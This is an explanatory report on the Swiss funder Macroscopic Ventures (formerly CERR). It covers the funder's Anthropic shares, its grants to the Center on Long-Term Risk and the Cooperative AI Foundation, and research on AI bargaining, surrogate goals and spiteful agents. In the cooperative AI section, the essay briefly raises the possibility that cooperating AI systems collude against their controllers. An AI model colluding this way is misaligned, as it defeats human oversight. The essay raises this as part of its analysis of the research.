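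The funder appears to have grown richer since 2023. On a nonprofit jobs site, Macroscopic Ventures describes itself as a team of 14 that puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments and expects to deploy "significantly more" in future. At that rate, the $150 million of February 2023 would have lasted eighteen months. But the $100 million is a ceiling, and the EA Forum entry lists Macroscopic's grants for 2025 as only about $30 million. Anthropic shares could explain the extra money, but so could new donors or other investments.

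### Can a funder of AI safety profit from an AI company?

Some of Macroscopic's grants pay for work on AI policy. If that work led to a law that forced AI companies to test their models for longer before release, the law might make people safer, but it could also cut Anthropic's profits and the value of any Anthropic shares that Macroscopic still owns. Macroscopic's staff might therefore favour researchers who are friendly to Anthropic, perhaps without noticing. Grantees might also hesitate to criticise a company that had made their funder rich.

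CERR's original investment helped Anthropic start, and Anthropic now competes to build the most powerful AI systems. If competition makes companies less careful, the investment may have added to the danger that CERR wanted to reduce. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects more broadly to the wealth and influence that Anthropic's success has given effective altruists. He notes that the company's own filing contains "apocalyptic warnings" about AI.

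One reply is that nobody at Macroscopic keeps the profits. Swiss company-register data from June 2026 list it as a non-profit association with no commercial interest, whose purposes include preventing technological risks, so any gain from its Anthropic investment should pay for more such work. This answers a charge of personal greed, but the staff may still care about their organisation's budget and influence, which both depend on its investments.

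A defender could also argue that Anthropic would have found investors anyway and is a better company to back than most of its rivals. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. It is hard to judge from a legal document how much good these arrangements do. The founders' own company controls 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, which leaves an ordinary shareholder with little power. Macroscopic could therefore hardly claim that keeping its shares lets it make Anthropic safer.

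For similar reasons, selling the shares now would do little to slow Anthropic down, because another investor would buy them and the company would lose no money. The strongest reason to sell is to protect Macroscopic's independence.

There is also a financial argument for keeping the Anthropic shares. If AI advances quickly, they will probably rise just when work on its dangers is most urgent, so Macroscopic would have more to give. This only works if it can sell in time and find good projects to fund. The price could also collapse for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. CERR has already seen how quickly a fortune in illiquid assets can shrink, and a second concentrated holding would expose its grantees to the same risk.

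Macroscopic is far from the only funder in this position. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offering price, and many employees may become large donors too, according to Pollard. If much of the money for AI safety comes from people who profit from Anthropic, researchers who want to criticise the company will have fewer independent funders to turn to. Macroscopic could help them by disclosing what it owns and by leaving decisions about grants that affect Anthropic to people with no stake in the company.

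## What the Swiss funder has paid for

In early May 2021, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a new British charity for research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. That September, it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory in the same field. These are the funder's largest known grants, and CERR made both partly on the advice of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which it was also funding. Both dates come from an older version of the EA Forum's entry on the funder, *Polaris Ventures*.

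### How CLR helped choose the first grants

Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began advising CERR in 2019, but they wanted to learn more before recommending grants. In 2020, according to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, they looked briefly at malevolent actors, efforts to widen people's moral concern, and research that combines machine learning with the study of bargaining. By the end of the year they were pursuing grants in the last of these areas. They had found open application rounds of little use, so they planned to seek out recipients themselves.

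The two big grants of 2021 closely match CLR's own plans. Its staff wanted to build up a research field around bargaining between AI systems, and they were talking to several universities about founding an academic institute. CLR's whole budget for 2021 was $1.83 million, too little to fund either on this scale, so CERR's money appears to have made both possible.

The Carnegie Mellon grant illustrates CLR's reliance on people its staff already knew. Vincent Conitzer, who leads the laboratory, and Caspar Oesterheld had written a 2020 paper together on bargaining. Oesterheld developed some of the paper's ideas while working at CLR's predecessor. CLR also runs a small grant fund separate from CERR. The *CLR Fund* page lists $100,000 for Oesterheld's graduate studies, and the fund's managers expected him to move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon.

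Conitzer may still have been a good choice, since in such a small field the best candidates may well be people the adviser already knows. But CLR's staff had not compared causes systematically, so they had little basis for saying that $18 million would do more good here than elsewhere. In October 2021 their own fund gave the University of Michigan $251,060, about a seventieth of CERR's $18 million, for closely related research on AI systems that bargain. The fund's managers disagreed about how valuable that line of research would ultimately be, but decided it was a bet worth taking.

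### CLR's ties to the funder

CLR's board had five seats in 2021. Ruairí Donnelly was its chair, and David Althaus, CERR's vice president, was a member until December, when Jonas Vollmer, another CERR board member, replaced him. CERR's people held two of the seats both before and after the change. Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) held another. The board chose CLR's leaders and settled its most serious disputes.

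This arrangement had advantages, because Donnelly knew CLR's work well and could judge its needs without long applications. But it weakened CLR's independence as an adviser and left CERR badly placed to decide impartially whether CLR deserved funding. The people involved understood this kind of problem. CLR's own fund refuses to make grants to CLR "because of the conflict of interest".

CLR did not depend heavily on CERR at first. In October 2020 it had enough reserves for about 6.5 months of its planned 2021 spending, or 7.3 months with CERR's commitments. Those commitments were worth roughly $120,000, less than one month's spending. A year later CLR had enough for 8.8 months, mainly thanks to CERR, and its staff warned of serious difficulties if that support ended.

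According to its audited accounts, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received £2.73 million from "related parties", meaning people and organisations with close ties to it, between July 2021 and the end of 2022. This was 81 per cent of its income. In 2023 the figure was £1.63 million, or 54 per cent. CLR doesn't name the related parties. The Swiss funder probably provided much of the money, but some may have come from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which passed on donations meant for CLR.

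The finances of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) worsened in late 2022. Its staff cut the 2023 budget by 30 per cent and took voluntary pay cuts so that the reserves would last six months. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* attributes the worsening finances to "recent events" but does not specify them. The collapse of FTX is the most likely explanation.

The two organisations are less closely tied today. Donnelly resigned from the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 3 July 2023, though Vollmer is still a trustee. CLR had planned to continue advising CERR in 2022, but its *Trustees' report* (2022) describes this advice as something it had given "in the past".

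Macroscopic Ventures still funds CLR, but so do several other institutions, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists two 2026 grants to CLR of $207,000 and $155,000. CLR had more than twelve months of reserves when its trustees approved the 2024 accounts in October 2025. It could therefore probably survive the loss of Macroscopic's support for a while, though it might have to shrink. Macroscopic's share of CLR's current income is unclear.

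### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Three CLR staff members formed the team that set up the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been a research fellow at CLR that year, joined them later. CLR also gave CAIF administrative support as it began operating. CAIF says its mission is to support research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, and still says it is backed by the $15 million commitment.

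Suppose two AI systems, acting for rival companies, have to divide $100 million. One considers an equal split fair. The other thinks its side deserves 70 per cent because it contributed more. If each has committed to refusing anything less than what it considers fair, they get nothing, though either deal would have left both better off. CLR's researchers call this a "normative disagreement" and, with Allan Dafoe, presented a paper on it at two machine learning workshops in 2021.

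CLR worries most about threats. If an AI system's opponent cares about preventing suffering, the most effective threat may be to cause suffering. In the example, failed bargaining loses some money, but the same failure between powerful systems might lead one of them to carry out such a threat on a vast scale, which would be an s-risk. Research that helps AI systems reach agreement would make this less likely.

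CLR's researchers argue that intelligence may not be enough to avoid wasteful conflict when several agreements would work. This is their reply to the objection that highly intelligent systems should learn to avoid such conflict without help. Two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but even very clever drivers can crash if each has learned a different rule. AI systems from different developers might likewise have different assumptions about each other, or about which agreement to settle on. CLR therefore thinks developers may need to coordinate on some features of their systems beforehand.

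Another idea is to make failed threats harmless. A developer could give an AI system a "surrogate goal", such as preventing the deletion of a worthless digital token, and make the system care about the token as much as it cares about preventing suffering. An opponent could then gain just as much by threatening to delete the token. If the two sides still failed to agree, the opponent would delete the token and nobody would get hurt. Surrogate goals are one way to achieve a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how the systems bargain that leaves no side worse off.

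This only works if opponents believe the system really cares about the token, and if its new goal doesn't invite more threats. In 2025 CLR's staff began drafting proposals for AI companies to make safe Pareto improvements more likely. According to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, they were also studying when such efforts might backfire.

There are broader doubts about cooperative AI as a way to reduce s-risks. Many conflicts between AI systems would destroy things people value without causing astronomical suffering, and much of the benefit may therefore come from preventing other disasters. Systems that cooperate well might also collude against the people supposed to control them. In their review of 2021, staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that their best ideas for reducing s-risks were still either indirect, such as doing more research, or "non-robust", meaning they needed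 more study before anyone tried them. That is a reason to fund research, as CERR did, but it doesn't suggest that the research will soon reduce the risk.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for Conitzer's laboratory, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, on top of CERR's $3 million. The lab aims to develop game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, for advanced AI agents. These agents may differ from human negotiators, for instance by being able to inspect each other's code and check whether a promise is sincere. The foundation's *Announcements* also mentions a $200,000 grant connected with the researcher Christian Schroeder de Witt.

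CAIF later helped pay for research at CLR on whether AI systems become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A spiteful system is willing to hurt others even when this also harms the system itself. The research is directly relevant to s-risks, because such a system might cause suffering for its own sake. But CLR had recommended the money for CAIF and helped set CAIF up before receiving the grant. Because the people involved know each other so well, an outside review of the grant would be more reassuring than their own judgement.

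CAIF has also found partners far outside this circle. In June 2026 it launched a joint call offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The partners include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; Google DeepMind; Google.org, Google's charitable arm; and ARIA, a British agency that funds research and development (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*).

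The call concerns groups of AI agents that belong to different people or companies. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, it draws partly on a Google DeepMind paper about the possibility that highly capable AI will emerge from a network of specialised agents instead of a single system. It also draws on ARIA's argument that such agents will need secure ways to make contracts with each other. Researchers can apply for money for work such as developing ways to monitor large numbers of agents.

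The joint call is the best evidence that CERR's $15 million helped build a field that others want to fund, but it is hard to know how much credit CERR deserves. Companies now use AI agents widely, so Google DeepMind and the others would have good reasons to study how agents interact even without CAIF. The call also covers much more than threats and failed bargaining, so only part of the research is likely to bear on s-risks.

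### New York University and the Institute for Law and AI

The EA Forum entry on Macroscopic lists New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program among the funder's past grantees. The program studies the minds and moral status of animals and AI systems. In May 2024 it announced a $6 million endowment, which would provide about $240,000 a year if 4 per cent were spent annually. The entry links to the announcement but doesn't give the funder's share.

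The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank that studies legal questions raised by AI, is on the same list, with no date or amount.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | May 2021 | $15 million committed |
| Carnegie Mellon University | September 2021 | $3 million committed |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2020 onwards | total unclear |
| NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program | unclear; endowment announced May 2024 | funder's share unclear |
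| Institute for Law and AI | unclear | unclear |

These grants are probably a small part of what the funder has paid for. Macroscopic gave away about $30 million in 2025, more than CERR's two big 2021 commitments combined, and the EA Forum entry doesn't list the recipients.

### Is Macroscopic still an s-risk funder?

The funder does its own research into what to prioritize. In a job advertisement for an operations manager, Macroscopic names three areas for its planned grants and investments of up to $100 million a year: artificial intelligence, "societal long-term risks" and animal welfare. The artificial intelligence area includes governance, policy, AI welfare and cooperative AI.

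AI governance could reduce s-risks by keeping the most powerful systems away from people who would misuse them. Macroscopic's interests include compute governance, or controlling access to the chips that AI needs, and information security, which makes AI models harder to steal. Both would also help against terrorists or ordinary criminals, so a funder could support them without being worried about s-risks. But they could backfire if they concentrated control of AI in a government that later came under a malevolent leader.

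Macroscopic uses the term "societal long-term risks" for malevolent actors, the subject of Althaus and Baumann's essay, and fanatical ideologies. Fanatics may refuse any compromise, and some believe their enemies deserve to suffer. If such people controlled advanced AI, they could cause suffering on purpose even if they weren't sadists.

AI welfare has the most direct connection to s-risks, since it covers Baumann's scenario of companies profiting from huge numbers of artificial minds that suffer. Rules would be easier to set before an industry depended on the practice. But nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, and rules to protect systems that feel nothing could be costly and might make dangerous ones harder to control. For now, this uncertainty makes a stronger case for research, such as the work at New York University, than for strict rules.

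The link is weakest for animal welfare. In 2020 the managers of CLR's fund gave $47,409 to the charity Animal Ethics for work on wild animal suffering, partly because they tentatively believed the work could change people's moral outlook for a long time. People who learn to care about wild animals might later care about artificial minds too. Macroscopic may fund animal welfare for the same reason, or it may just want to help animals alive today.

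Macroscopic does not present itself as an s-risk funder. Neither the job advertisement nor its profile on a nonprofit jobs site mentions s-risks, and the profile refers instead to "a future guided by reason and compassion". The EA Forum entry describes Macroscopic's concern about conflict as a concern about *existential* risks. This is not entirely new, since CERR's stated mission was to improve "the quality of life of future generations", and in 2023 the entry on Polaris listed fields such as game theory, population ethics and peace studies.

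Macroscopic's leaders may be deliberately vague, avoiding the term "s-risk" for the same reason that CLR left "suffering" out of its name. Most of Macroscopic's priorities still match the causes of s-risks that CLR and Baumann worry about, and it continues to fund CLR, whose stated goal is to reduce s-risks. But these priorities would also make sense for a funder that cared equally about human extinction, animals and the welfare of AI systems. The available evidence can't show how much weight Macroscopic still gives to preventing astronomical suffering.
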